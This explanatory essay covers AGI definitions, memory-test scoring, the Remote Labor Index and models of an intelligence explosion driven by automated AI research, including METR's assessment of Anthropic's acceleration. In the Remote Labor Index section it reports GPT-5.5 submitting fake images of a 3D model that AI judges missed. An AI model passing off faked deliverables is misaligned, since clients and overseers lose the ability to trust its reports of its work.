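The AGI test covers this ability under long-term memory storage. A tester might teach the model a made-up cipher, give it a 3,000-word story, or show it cartoon aliens and tell it their names. The model then goes through 48 hours' worth of other experiences before the tester asks about the material in a new session. For other tasks, the model goes through a week's worth of experiences first. GPT-4 and GPT-5 scored zero on every part of long-term memory storage.

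The usual substitute for long-term memory is a long context window, which lets a model take in a whole body of code or months of correspondence at once. Hendrycks and colleagues call this a "capability contortion", meaning the use of a strength to cover a weakness. It is expensive, can overload the model's attention, and fails on tasks that require days or weeks of accumulated context. They suggest a module that keeps adjusting the weights as the model gains experience, such as a LoRA adapter, a small set of extra weights that developers can train without changing the original ones.

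Updating a network's weights on new material tends to make it lose some of what it learned before. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting and have studied it since the late 1980s. A useful method has to teach the model the filing rules without making it worse at chemistry.

Khoja and Hiscott consider this gap the most uncertain, both in how developers will close it and in when. They still think that closing it probably won't take a paradigm shift and that "an o1-preview moment" may be enough, because the leading companies are now working hard on the problem and have ideas about it. In August 2025, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind named memory as a key missing capability, and Sam Altman of OpenAI said that people wanted it. Dario Amodei of Anthropic suggested training models specifically to learn from their context, or updating their weights while they read it, and considered both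 ideas very close to what developers already had.

These remarks show that the companies want continual learning, but they are weaker evidence that the companies will soon achieve it. Nobody can schedule a breakthrough, and researchers have failed to solve many other problems quickly despite having money and attention. The comparison with o1-preview also starts from a success, whereas a fair estimate of the odds would include problems that researchers worked on just as hard and did not solve.

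The history of reasoning models supports Khoja and Hiscott's argument better than the executives' remarks do. OpenAI's o1-preview, which was trained to think step by step well, came only 28 months after the trick of telling a model to do so. Keeping notes and rereading long contexts are comparable tricks for memory, and Amodei's first suggestion amounts to training models to use one of them well. This is a single precedent, and a model can check a sum far more quickly than it can find out whether a note will be useful next month. But it shows how a workaround can become an ability without a new kind of network.

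### Whether the rules guarantee a zero

The memory tests take place in a new session with external tools switched off. A model with frozen weights retains nothing between sessions, so it has to score zero. A critic can fairly object that this score is weak evidence of what a complete system can do. People use diaries and address books without being considered less intelligent. A model that could save a text file would probably pass some of the tasks, such as recalling a phone number or a shopping list, or remembering that a user likes the Oxford comma.

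Hendrycks and colleagues reply that such workarounds hide a weakness and can mislead people about when AGI will arrive. In their view, a search tool that retrieves facts from a database is no substitute for a memory that changes with experience. This is convincing for skills, because somebody who has done a job for a year usually does it better than a newcomer with that person's notes. It is less convincing for simple facts such as phone numbers, which can be looked up when needed.

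The rule is also hard to reconcile with how the researchers treated reasoning. A chain of thought uses fluent writing to make up for the limited computation behind each token. Yet they tested GPT-5 in its "Auto" mode, which can reason at length before answering, and counted the results as the model's own ability. They could answer that the model produces the chain itself, with nothing added from outside, but the same can be true of notes, which a model can also write for itself.

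The dispute matters to Hendrycks's wider argument mainly because it affects timing. If notes and long contexts are good enough, AI could have most of an AGI's practical abilities before anyone makes the missing breakthrough, and the events in the later steps of his argument could begin sooner than the test suggests. If they are not good enough, systems that look impressive on an afternoon's work will keep failing at work that builds up over months.

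### What a single total can hide

Hendrycks and colleagues give the example of a model that is perfect at everything except memory storage. With ten points for each ability, it would score 90%. They warn that a kind of "amnesia" would severely limit such a model, and they recommend publishing all ten scores beside the total. Khoja and Hiscott's forecast uses a score above 95% as its threshold, which this model could not reach.

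Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, goes further and changes how the ten scores combine. An ordinary average lets a strength make up for any weakness, however severe. Fourati replaces it with a family of averages:

M(p) = ((s₁ᵖ + s₂ᵖ + … + s₁₀ᵖ) / 10)^(1/p)

Here s₁ to s₁₀ are the scores for the ten abilities, with 1 as full marks. When p is 1, the formula gives the ordinary average. As p falls, the lowest scores reduce the result more. At p = 0, the geometric mean, which is the tenth root of the scores' product, replaces the formula. At p = −1, the formula gives the harmonic mean, which penalizes low scores even more. The final score is the average of M(p) over all values of p from −1 to 1. Because a score of zero would make some of these calculations impossible, Fourati replaces it with one millionth.

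The model that lacks only memory storage has an ordinary average of 90%. Its score is almost exactly 81% (0.9²) at p = 0.5, about 25% (the tenth root of one millionth) at p = 0, and close to zero when p is clearly negative. Averaging over the whole range of p gives about 38%.

| System | p = 1 | p = 0.5 | p = 0 | p = −0.5 | p = −1 | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 27% | 16% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 7% |
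| GPT-5 | 58% | 50% | 16% | 0% | 0% | 24% |
| Perfect except for memory storage | 90% | 81% | 25% | 0% | 0% | 38% |

(Fourati's ordinary average for GPT-5 is one point higher than the original total.)

Fourati regards even 24% as generous, because the scores for the ten abilities are averages that hide failures. GPT-5 scored 70% for reasoning, for example, even though it scored zero for adapting to a rule that changes without warning. But the final score depends heavily on the small number used in place of zero. If that number were one hundredth instead of one millionth, the model that lacks only memory storage would score about 56% instead of 38%.

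Fourati also points out that GPT-5's results on ARC-AGI-2, about 10% to 18%, are much closer to 24% than to 58%. The two measures probably no longer match, because GPT-5.6 has since passed 90% on ARC-AGI-2, while any model with a zero for memory storage can score at most 38% on Fourati's measure.

The stricter measure lowers the estimate of AI's progress but strengthens the case that memory is holding it back. Fourati considers a version of GPT-5 whose memory storage score rises from zero to 30%, with everything else unchanged. Its ordinary average rises by only three points, to 61%, but its score on the stricter measure more than doubles, from 24% to about 55%. If Fourati's way of combining the scores is right, a single breakthrough in continual learning would matter far more than the original scoring suggests.

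Changing the weights makes less difference. Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, objects that equal weighting makes a strong claim, that every ability matters equally. A slow system can still learn and reason, while one that retains nothing can't build on its experience. Reynolds offers illustrative weights, based largely on how closely each ability goes with general intelligence in people. They range from 14% for reasoning down to 6% for speed, and with them GPT-5 would score about 64% instead of 57%. But these weights make memory storage count for less than equal weighting does, though Reynolds's argument implies it should count for more. It gets only 7%, so a model that lacked only memory storage would score 93%.

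Hendrycks and colleagues accept that other weights could be reasonable. They chose equal ones because they do not know which abilities matter most in AI. On-the-spot reasoning predicts people's performance on other mental tasks well, but that may not hold for a language model. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), a review of rival definitions, distinguishes the list of abilities from the weights and adapted tests. The list comes from a theory that predates the dispute about AGI, so nobody could have drawn it up to make a particular model look good or bad. The weights and adapted tests were chosen later, for AI.

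### What 2026 adds

In August 2026, the website for *A Definition of AGI* still listed scores only for GPT-4 and GPT-5. The clearest newer evidence about breadth comes from the Remote Labor Index, a test of paid work created by the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI. It consists of 240 real freelance projects in 23 fields, including architecture, video animation and data analysis. According to Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index*, the projects represent more than 6,000 hours of professional work worth over $140,000. An agent, a model that works through a task on its own using software tools, attempts each project from start to finish. Its score is the share of projects on which human judges consider its result at least as good as the professional's.

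When the index appeared in October 2025, the best agent scored 2.5%. 新智元's *AI打工大排行* (2026), a Chinese news report on the next large round of tests, gives 16.1% for Anthropic's Fable 5 in July 2026, 8.3% for its Opus 4.8 and 6.3% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. In November, Anthropic reported 41.3% for Fable 5.2 at high effort, and about 21% for both Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. On 240 projects, a rise from 2.5% to 41.3% is a rise from six successes to about 99.

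Changes to the test setup, as well as better models, contributed to the rise. The Decoder reports that in the July round, agents could operate graphical programs directly, had more than 30 professional applications and could work on each project for up to 24 hours. A second agent acted as a demanding client and sent poor work back for revision. Fable 5 also had a spending limit of $150 a project, compared with $50 for the others, because its tokens cost more. American export controls interrupted its test after 218 projects. Even if it had failed all the remaining 22, it would have scored 14.6%, well ahead of the other two.

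Human judges matter a great deal for this test because the AI judges that the Center for AI Safety tried overestimated GPT-5.5's success rate almost threefold. In one case, GPT-5.5 submitted fake images of a three-dimensional model, and a judge could detect this only by opening the file and examining the shape.

The rise supports the view that ordinary research can produce large gains. The score grew about 16-fold in 13 months, on work that often requires the visual skills GPT-5 lacked. But the rise is not evidence about continual learning, because an agent does not need to remember one project while doing the next. Jobs usually require remembering earlier work, and the lack of such memory may be part of why no model met Epoch AI's standard for an employee on Epoch's own office tasks.

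Definitions of AGI based on work set a different threshold. Todd's *Do we already have AGI?* describes a Google DeepMind scale on which a "competent" AGI must outperform half of skilled adults at a wide range of non-physical tasks. The 2025 version placed models one level lower, at "emerging". Todd compares AI with skilled people because employers hire specialists, not people picked at random. A model could therefore pass Hendrycks's test and still be worse than the people it would replace. Another could take over much specialist work while scoring zero for memory. Hendrycks and colleagues allow for this by listing AI that can do all of AI research as a separate milestone, which could come before or after AGI.

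## How automated AI research could feed on itself

Hendrycks's third premise is that sufficiently capable AI could take over AI research. Each advance in AI would then also improve the researchers, so progress could lead to further progress. How strong this feedback is depends on how much adding researchers would achieve and how quickly good ideas run out.

### From Turing to Hendrycks

In 1951 the British mathematician Alan Turing suggested that a machine with human abilities "would not take long to outstrip our feeble powers". *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) quotes a mechanism that another British mathematician, I. J. Good, proposed in 1965. Good imagined an "ultraintelligent machine" that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so the machine could design better machines than people can. Good called the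 result an "intelligence explosion".

Twenty years later Ray Solomonoff, an early AI researcher, calculated how fast the loop could run. Computer speeds had been doubling about every two years. If AI did the research behind that trend, each doubling would make the researchers twice as fast, and the next doubling would take half as long. The first would take two years, the second one year and the third six months, so an infinite number of doublings would take four years in total. Ord points out that each doubling of real chips has needed more research and money than the last, which Solomonoff's calculation leaves out. Most of the modern debate is about how much difference that makes.

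*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) brought the idea to an audience concerned with national security. Hendrycks wrote the paper with Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang, then chief executive of Scale AI. In a Lawfare podcast, *Dan Hendrycks on National Security in the Age of Superintelligent AI* (Frazier, Hendrycks and Patja, 2025), he said that reasoning models were partly why they published when they did. Models were improving very quickly at software engineering and other technical work, which makes up much of AI research.

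### Recursion, explosion and self-editing

In AI-assisted research, an engineer asks a model to write the code for an experiment, reads the results and decides what to try next. This is already routine at the leading companies. In an intelligence recursion, a population of AIs chooses and runs the experiments without the engineer, and designs the next generation of AIs, which then does the same.

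Hendrycks and colleagues distinguish this from an older picture in which a single AI edits itself. In *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*, an interview recorded in July 2026, Ord associates the older picture with Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk. In that picture, one program repeatedly rewrites its own source code and reaches superintelligence before anyone can intervene. Today's loop involves thousands of people and AI systems, with AI taking on coding and simple experiments first.

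A recursion leads to an intelligence explosion if the rounds of improvement come fast enough and don't soon level off. It could instead speed research up by a fixed amount, or stall after a few months of progress. In his paper, Ord uses "recursive self-improvement" for all these cases, including those where people still do nearly all the work. A company that reports recursive self-improvement may mean little more than that its engineers have good coding tools.

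### A million researchers and a tenfold speed-up

Hendrycks and colleagues illustrate a recursion with a short calculation. They start with one AI that does world-class AI research at about the pace of today's AIs, which they put at 100 times the pace of a human. Somebody then copies it 10,000 times:

10,000 copies × 100 times human pace = the work of 1,000,000 researchers

On the podcast Hendrycks went as high as 100,000 copies, and compared them with the 200 or so researchers he thought OpenAI had.

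The example assumes an AI with world-class skill at AI research, and the calculation would apply to an AGI only if it had that skill. Hendrycks measures AGI against a well-educated adult, but most well-educated adults could not design a better language model, and a million of them might not manage it either. An AI with the necessary research skill might also start a recursion while still failing the AGI test on vision or rhythm. Hendrycks told Frazier and colleagues that it is sometimes more useful to ask when AI will have a particular risky capability than when it will become AGI, because AI can be very good at some things and poor at others.

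A large company could plausibly run the million copies Hendrycks describes. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) estimate how many AI researchers a company could run from the number of tokens it can generate. The group includes Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most cited AI researchers, and staff of OpenAI and Anthropic. OpenAI can generate roughly 10 trillion tokens a day. On a test of AI research tasks, models wrote an average of about 500,000 tokens in runs of up to eight hours, the length of a working day. Dividing the daily total by 500,000 gives 20 million researchers. Chan and colleagues widen this to between 2 million and 200 million, so Hendrycks's million is below their range.

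The estimate assumes that AI as good as a top researcher would cost no more to run than today's models. It is also based on how much text models happened to write in a day's run, which may be far less than they would need to write to match an expert.

A million automated researchers would speed up progress by far less than a million times, because they would duplicate one another's work, wait for experiments and run short of good ideas. Hendrycks and colleagues allow for this by assuming a speed-up of only ten times, which would still fit a decade of AI development into a year. They don't derive the figure, but it is modest for a workforce of that size. If a company has 2,000 researchers now, a million is 500 times as many, or about nine doublings. Progress would become ten times as fast if each doubling raised the pace by 29%. That would be easy to achieve if a shortage of researchers is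 what limits progress, but it may be impossible if the limit is something else.

In an intelligence explosion, the pace of progress keeps rising. A steady tenfold speed-up would not qualify, because it would deliver a decade's worth of progress every year without getting any faster.

### When progress speeds up

In *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, a report for the research group Forethought, Eth and Davidson (2025) set out a condition for automated AI research to feed on itself. They assume that AI has automated all AI research and that the stock of chips is fixed, so further progress has to come from better software (algorithms, training methods and data).

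Their simplest example measures research in papers. One AI writes one paper a month, and after two papers it has learned enough to make AI twice as efficient. The same chips can then run two AIs. Suppose the next doubling takes six papers and the one after that takes 18, because the easy discoveries have already been made. Two AIs need three months to write six papers, and four AIs need four and a half months to write 18, so each doubling takes longer than the last even though the workforce keeps growing.

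Now suppose the second doubling takes only three papers and the third takes four and a half. Ideas are still getting harder to find, but the workforce grows faster than the difficulty. The doublings take two months, then one and a half, then a little over one. If the pattern continued, infinitely many doublings would fit into eight months.

Eth and Davidson summarise the contest in one number, r. It is the number of times software capability doubles when the total research effort ever spent on it doubles. They count an improvement in ability as a doubling if it adds as much research output as running twice as many copies would. For software to double once, total effort must grow by a factor of 2^(1/r). Each doubling therefore takes 2^(1/r) times as much new work as the one before, with twice the workforce to do it:

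length of a doubling ÷ length of the previous one = 2^(1/r) ÷ 2

When r is 1.2, each doubling requires 1.78 times as much work as the last but has twice the workforce, so it takes 11% less time. When r is 0.7, each doubling requires 2.69 times as much work, so it takes 35% more time even with twice the workforce. In every case in the table, the first doubling takes 12 months.

| r | First doubling | Second | Third | Fourth |
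|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 12 months | 16 months | 22 months | 29 months |
| 1 | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months |
| 1.2 | 12 months | 10.7 months | 9.5 months | 8.5 months |
| 3 | 12 months | 7.6 months | 4.8 months | 3 months |

Progress speeds up whenever r is above 1, but the acceleration can be slow if the first doubling takes a long time. If r is 1.2 and the first doubling takes 12 months, it takes about four and a half years for the doubling time to halve. If the first doubling takes one month, it takes about four and a half months. Eth and Davidson think software efficiency now doubles roughly every six months, and guess that full automation might cut that to a month or two.

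A fast start can also make up for a low r. If r were 0.7 and the first doubling took one month, software would still improve about 30-fold in a bit under a year. Eth and Davidson consider this roughly comparable to a year of progress in today's leading systems, including gains from extra hardware. Progress would then slow, but AI that could already do all of AI research would by that point have improved rapidly for another year. Hendrycks's argument depends on AI becoming very capable faster than people can respond, and an r below 1 would not rule that out.

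### What the estimates of r are worth

No one can yet measure r for AIs doing all the research, so researchers estimate it from human research. They divide the rate at which software has improved by the rate at which research effort has grown. In Eth and Davidson's roughest case, algorithms of all kinds improved by a median of 28% a year while the numbers of American programmers and computer science graduates grew by about 7%, which gives an r of 4.

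*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) makes a new estimate from AI's efficiency and lists it alongside earlier ones. The ranges are 90% or 95% intervals.

| Basis of the estimate | Central value of r | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53 to 1.12 |
| AI efficiency, mainly the computation needed to run language models | 1.07 | 0.45 to 2.52 |
| Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73 to 2.09 |
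| Language models | 1.89 | 1.07 to 3.21 |

Most of the central values are above 1, but only the range for language models is entirely above 1. Language models are the most relevant case because automated researchers would most likely be built on them. But the estimate is based on the efficiency of training models, and the number of automated researchers depends more directly on the cost of running the models.

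Eth and Davidson first estimated a range of about 1 to 4, which included an allowance for improvements that the efficiency figures leave out, such as better tools and entirely new abilities. They then lowered it to between 0.5 and 2 because past researchers had a growing supply of chips, while the automated researchers in their scenario would not. They were reluctant to give a probability for a software intelligence explosion, but put it at between 30% and 60% if hardware stayed constant and nobody intervened.

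The estimates of r could be too high or too low. Chan and colleagues note that computing power and research grew together, so some of the progress attributed to researchers may have come from added computing power, which would make r too high. But most estimates leave out gains made after pre-training, including much of what turned ordinary models into reasoning models. That omission could make r too low. Counting researchers by the names on published papers adds an error that could go either way.

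Chan and colleagues also calculate what an r of about 1.4 would mean after full automation. Starting with a doubling time of four and a half months, they find that progress would be ten times as fast as today after about 17 months. But the estimates behind this result imply that doubling the number of researchers more than doubles the rate of progress. Models of research usually assume that it less than doubles the rate, because people duplicate one another's work. If twice the researchers made exactly twice the progress, the same r would give a tenfold speed-up after about 23 months. The speed-up occurs under both assumptions, but the six-month difference shows that its date is only a rough estimate.

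### Whether ideas run out faster than before

The value of r already accounts for ideas getting harder to find, so this is not a separate reason to expect a stall. Tadepalli gives two examples of gains that AI research has already used up: removing duplicated text from training data, and correcting the balance between the size of a model and the amount of data used to train it. An r above 1 means the growing workforce has more than made up for the loss of such opportunities.

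The past may still be a poor guide to a world with a fixed number of chips. Each larger generation of hardware let researchers try methods that had been useless at smaller scales, which gave them a new supply of easy discoveries. The Transformer, for example, brings large gains at high training compute and fairly small ones at low compute. Automated researchers with no new chips would have to keep searching at the same scale, and Eth and Davidson accept that returns might then fall much more steeply. There is no good data on by how much, because nobody has tried to advance AI for long without new hardware.

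### Whether experiments need more chips

Researchers test ideas by training models, which takes compute. Without more chips, a million automated researchers might spend most of their time waiting to run experiments.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, show that the outcome depends on how well research labour can substitute for compute. If more thought can easily replace experiments, an explosion requires roughly Eth and Davidson's condition. If it cannot, the condition is much stricter, because progress would have to accelerate even with a fixed number of human researchers. Ideas would then have to get easier to find as the field advanced, whereas across science they usually get harder to find.

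Eth and Davidson reply that better software reduces the compute that experiments need. If an algorithm let people train a model the size of GPT-3 on a laptop, every researcher with a laptop could run an experiment that once required a data centre. Researchers can also learn from small trials, as OpenAI did when it predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth as much compute. Abundant careful labour could also catch mistakes before an experiment starts and stop the experiment as soon as the result is clear.

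The reply that experiments will need less compute works only if their size stays fixed. If a better algorithm cuts the compute needed for all training and experiments to a tenth, developers can train a model that is effectively ten times as large on the same chips. An experiment that is informative only at, say, a tenth of the size of the leading model would then need as much compute as before. Chan and colleagues report that the limited data available point against a software-only explosion if experiments have to grow in this way, and that nobody knows whether they do. OpenAI's success in predicting aspects of GPT-4's performance from smaller models gives some support to the view that small trials are enough, but predicting how well a known method will scale is easier than finding out whether a new one works.

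This seems the most serious of the objections, because it could hold no matter how clever or numerous the automated researchers became. It applies to an explosion that relies on software alone. Companies are still buying chips, and AI could help design better ones, though factories take years to build.

### Work that stays with people

Suppose AI could do 90% of the work in every research project instantly, but people still had to do the rest. Researchers who spent all their time on the remaining 10% would finish ten times as many projects, and adding more AIs would not increase that number. Research could therefore speed up tenfold while people still did some of the work, but an explosion would require their share to keep shrinking.

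Tadepalli builds this into a model with two conditions. AI must take over new kinds of research task fast enough, and the compute it needs for tasks it can already do must fall fast enough. Neither can replace the other, because running more copies of a weak researcher does not produce the work of a great one. Tadepalli doubts that any number of first-year computer science students would do better research than Alec Radford, who led the work on OpenAI's original GPT models. Conversely, if AI learns new tasks without needing less compute for each, the same chips must be shared among more tasks, leaving less computing time for each one.

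To estimate how fast AI takes over new tasks, Tadepalli uses METR's time horizon, the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. Tadepalli combines the horizon's growth with the spread of lengths among 96 of METR's test tasks, and estimates that each doubling of the horizon automates about 60% of the research work still left to people. The resulting return is 3.45, well above the 1 that an explosion requires, with a range from 0.60 to 8.22. The return for efficiency is closer to that threshold, at 1.07.

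Tadepalli then ran 200,000 simulations with values drawn from the plausible ranges, and both conditions held in 49% of them. Tadepalli warns that this is not the probability of an explosion, because the figure depends on ranges chosen to span the published evidence. The simulations are more useful for showing where the uncertainty comes from. Efficiency was the tighter constraint in 80% of them, and knowing its growth rate exactly would remove 45% of the uncertainty about the outcome, more than knowing everything else in the model.

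The result for new tasks is probably too optimistic, because it depends on length being the only thing that makes a task hard to automate and on METR's tasks resembling the whole of AI research. In *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*, Ord argues that coding may not be the bottleneck. Researchers also have to decide which experiments are worth running, notice conceptual problems and invent new kinds of network, and he does not think current systems have shown those abilities. A task such as choosing a good research question has no obvious length. If AI learned every other kind of task first, the horizon could keep doubling while the human share of the work stopped shrinking.

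### Slow loops and ceilings

Even a fully automated laboratory has to wait for training runs, which can take three months or more. Ord calls the time for one round of the feedback loop the generation time, and shows that it limits how explosive growth can be. In the equations behind r, improvements feed back continuously, so capability becomes infinite at a finite date for any r above 1. If each round takes a minimum time, only finitely many rounds fit into any finite period, and capability stays finite however much each round adds.

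Eth and Davidson answer that developers could use part of each efficiency gain to shorten training runs. If the first run took two months and each later run took 90% as long as the one before, any number of runs would fit into 20 months. If each took 75% as long, they would fit into eight months. Ord thinks it very unlikely that the time could keep shrinking towards zero, because every kind of improvement seems to need some minimum period.

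His objection rules out infinite growth, which hardly anyone expected, but still allows very fast growth. He describes a plausible course in which progress speeds up as machines replace people, holds at a much faster steady rate once the loop can't get any shorter, and finally levels off. AI could still far surpass human ability during the middle stage.

How far the feedback loop could carry AI progress depends on how much software can improve. Software on a fixed set of chips cannot improve forever, so r must eventually fall below 1. Eth and Davidson see no reason why the limit should lie just above human level. They roughly estimate that a human brain performs about 10²⁴ operations between birth and productive adulthood, while the largest training runs in early 2025 used close to 10²⁶. Just matching the brain's efficiency would therefore be a hundredfold improvement in training, or between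 six and seven doublings. However, estimates of the brain's computing power are very uncertain, and the brain's efficiency does not show that neural networks can match it.

Ord lists several limits that AI progress could reach sooner. The best possible neural network might be far worse than the best possible AI, and no amount of computation would supply knowledge that nobody has written down. He also points out that models like Eth and Davidson's mainly describe what he calls a "labour explosion", enormous growth in the amount of AI work. More work of the same quality is not superintelligence; the workforce would still have to discover how to build a better mind, and r does not measure how hard that is. In the interview, he says an intelligence explosion probably won't happen but is credible enough to prepare for.

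### What reasoning models change

None of these models requires another sudden advance once the loop has begun. Eth and Davidson assume only ordinary improvements that feed back into research. Hendrycks argues that a jump like the one that produced reasoning models matters because it could bring AI to the point where the loop can start. Inference-time reasoning would also help the loop in some ways and hinder it in others.

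Chan and colleagues note that text on the internet is on course to grow too slowly to sustain even the present rate of progress after 2028. A reasoning model can provide more training data, because developers can train the next model on its attempts that pass an automatic check. If the new model can reach the same answers in fewer steps, it can use the saved steps on harder problems, and the developer can repeat the process.

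Much of AI research suits learning by trial and error, since an AI can change a training program, run it and see whether the result improves. Other subjects suit it less. In Ord's example, an AI learning to run a café this way might have to run 100,000 unprofitable ones first. Some parts of AI research have a similar problem, because it may take a year to find out whether a line of work was the right one to pursue.

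Longer reasoning also lets a model do research that it could not do with a quick answer, so the first AI to match expert researchers may arrive sooner, but it may be very expensive to run. Eth and Davidson consider a case in which AI has to think for thousands of seconds to do what an expert does in one. Ten million copies would then do the work of only a few thousand people. In Hendrycks's example, if each AI researcher needed a thousand times as much compute as he assumes, the chips for 10,000 copies would run only ten. At 100 times human speed, those ten would do the work of 1,000 people, fewer than some companies already employ.

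The shortage would ease as costs fell, though perhaps more slowly than prices suggest. The earlier estimate that a thousandfold excess would disappear in 2.7 years relied partly on better hardware, which a software-only recursion would not have. Tadepalli's main source for efficiency excludes hardware gains and gives a fall of about 3.2-fold a year. At that rate, the same excess would last almost six years. Automated researchers could shorten the wait by improving efficiency themselves, but at first there would be few of them, and they would compete for chips with experiments, training-data production and paying customers.

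## What the evidence says about AI speeding up AI research

The conditions in the previous section apply to a loop in which AI does all the research. At present, people and AI do it together. Company records show work shifting to AI very quickly, and outside auditors estimate that one company's pace of progress has roughly doubled. But AI failed in tests that asked it to answer an open research question on its own.

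### Code and delegated work

A September 2026 paper on intelligence explosions by Chan and colleagues collects the leading developers' own figures. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and an Anthropic co-founder, Jack Clark, co-wrote it in a personal capacity. At Anthropic, AI's share of approved code rose from low single digits in January 2025 to over 80% in May 2026, as *The window for action may close* (Stan, 2026) reports. The share of the company's research and development work that AI did with only high-level supervision rose from about 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August. OpenAI reported in September that its systems routinely completed research tasks that would take staff days.

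The first figure measures how much of the code AI writes, which is different from how fast research moves. If engineers write as much code as before and AI adds enough to account for 80% of the total, the company produces five times as much code. Research would be five times as fast only if a shortage of code had been the only thing slowing it down.

In July 2026 Thomas Kwa of METR, which measures models' time horizons, estimated how much the eightfold rise in code output reported by Anthropic might speed up research. Kwa's model assumes that researchers once spent half their time on code and now divide their time in whatever way is most productive. The estimated speedup depends on how well extra code can replace other work, such as choosing experiments and interpreting results. The table gives Kwa's two extreme cases and one in between, with the missing values filled in from the same model.

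| How well code replaces other research work | Speed-up in coding | Share of time spent coding | Speed-up in research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poorly | 23-fold | 17% | 2.75-fold |
| Moderately | 8-fold | 50% | 2.8-fold |
| Very well | 4.2-fold | 95% | about 3-fold |

In the first case, researchers use AI to write eight times as much code in a third of the time they used to spend coding, and they spend the hours saved on the rest of their work. In the last, coding is only about four times as fast, and researchers spend almost all their time on it. In both cases, eight times the code yields about three times the research. Kwa notes that others at METR disagree with the assumptions. The result could also be too high if much of the new code tests ideas that nobody would previously have thought worth testing.

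The rise from 1% to 26% is closer to what Hendrycks's premise requires, because it measures work that AI does largely by itself. But if AI did 26% of the work instantly and people did the rest at their old speed, research would be only about 1.35 times as fast (1 ÷ 0.74). The real gain could be larger, since AI also helps with the remaining 74%, or smaller if people delegate the least important work first.

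Companies also ask their researchers how much AI helps them. METR (2026) reviewed one such survey, which Anthropic had used in February to argue that its models posed very little risk of automating research. METR agreed with the conclusion but considered the survey weak evidence for it. The sample was small, the questions were coarse, and earlier METR research had shown that people struggle to answer such questions accurately. Anthropic had also counted one missing response as a "no".

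### METR's assessment of Anthropic

A better measure is how fast the models improve. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the most thorough attempt to measure this from inside a company. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks from 12 August. They interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal data on test scores, training compute, staff numbers and AI use. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that they did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models.

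METR concluded that Anthropic is probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. A well-specified task, such as writing a program that must pass a set of tests, has a clear standard of success. The earlier period includes the arrival of reasoning models, so the new acceleration is in addition to the one that followed o1.

The published estimate uses AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which includes scores for models the company has not released. According to Bot Mutiny's summary, *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the results depend a good deal on the method.

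| Basis of the estimate | Pace since October 2025, compared with before |
|---|---|
| Main analysis of Anthropic's index | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Alternative ways of analysing it | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 times, though 1.3 or 3 would not surprise it |

METR gives two possible reasons for the lower figure across all developers. The index may have scored Anthropic's older models too low, which would make the company's recent progress look too steep. Or other companies may tune their models more closely to benchmarks, in which case the comparison would understate Anthropic's lead. Anthropic's models also answer most questions correctly on many of the tests, which makes further improvement harder to measure.

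Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that the public models alone could fit a single jump with the release of Mythos, Anthropic's largest family of models, followed by progress at the old rate. Data from the unreleased models rule that out, and adding the latest of these models raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9. But a jump could still account for part of the rise. On the forum LessWrong, dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's graph without Anthropic's mid-sized models and found that a jump at Mythos followed by a slope 1.63 times as steep as before also fitted well. If that explanation is right, a larger model produced some of the acceleration, and the lasting change in pace is smaller than a doubling.

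METR guesses that AI is responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration. The main estimate is that the pace is now 1.9 times what it was, so AI would account for about 0.7 of the 0.9 increase and other causes for about 0.2. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, but thinks factors other than AI probably contributed to the first part of the acceleration, in late 2025.

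Outsiders can't check the 80% figure because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from the report, and said it wanted to avoid helping other developers speed up. The missing material includes estimates of algorithmic progress and details of possible bottlenecks. According to METR, much of it was open to more than one interpretation, and Anthropic's own researchers were also very uncertain about it. Readers can see from the trend in test scores that progress sped up, but they have to trust METR about why.

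There are some reasons to trust METR's analysis. METR took no payment apart from free use of Anthropic's models for the work. It disclosed that one team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work. It also acknowledged that it could lose access to companies in future if it criticised the redactions. But METR had less control over the scope of the work. Partway through, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divides its compute between safety and making models more capable.

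METR also disagreed with Anthropic in public. In the risk report it published in August, Anthropic put the speed-up from AI at less than twofold. Brinsa reports in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) that a private version of the report gave a central estimate just below two and called it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 using one of the indicators in the private version. METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the models Anthropic had in mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

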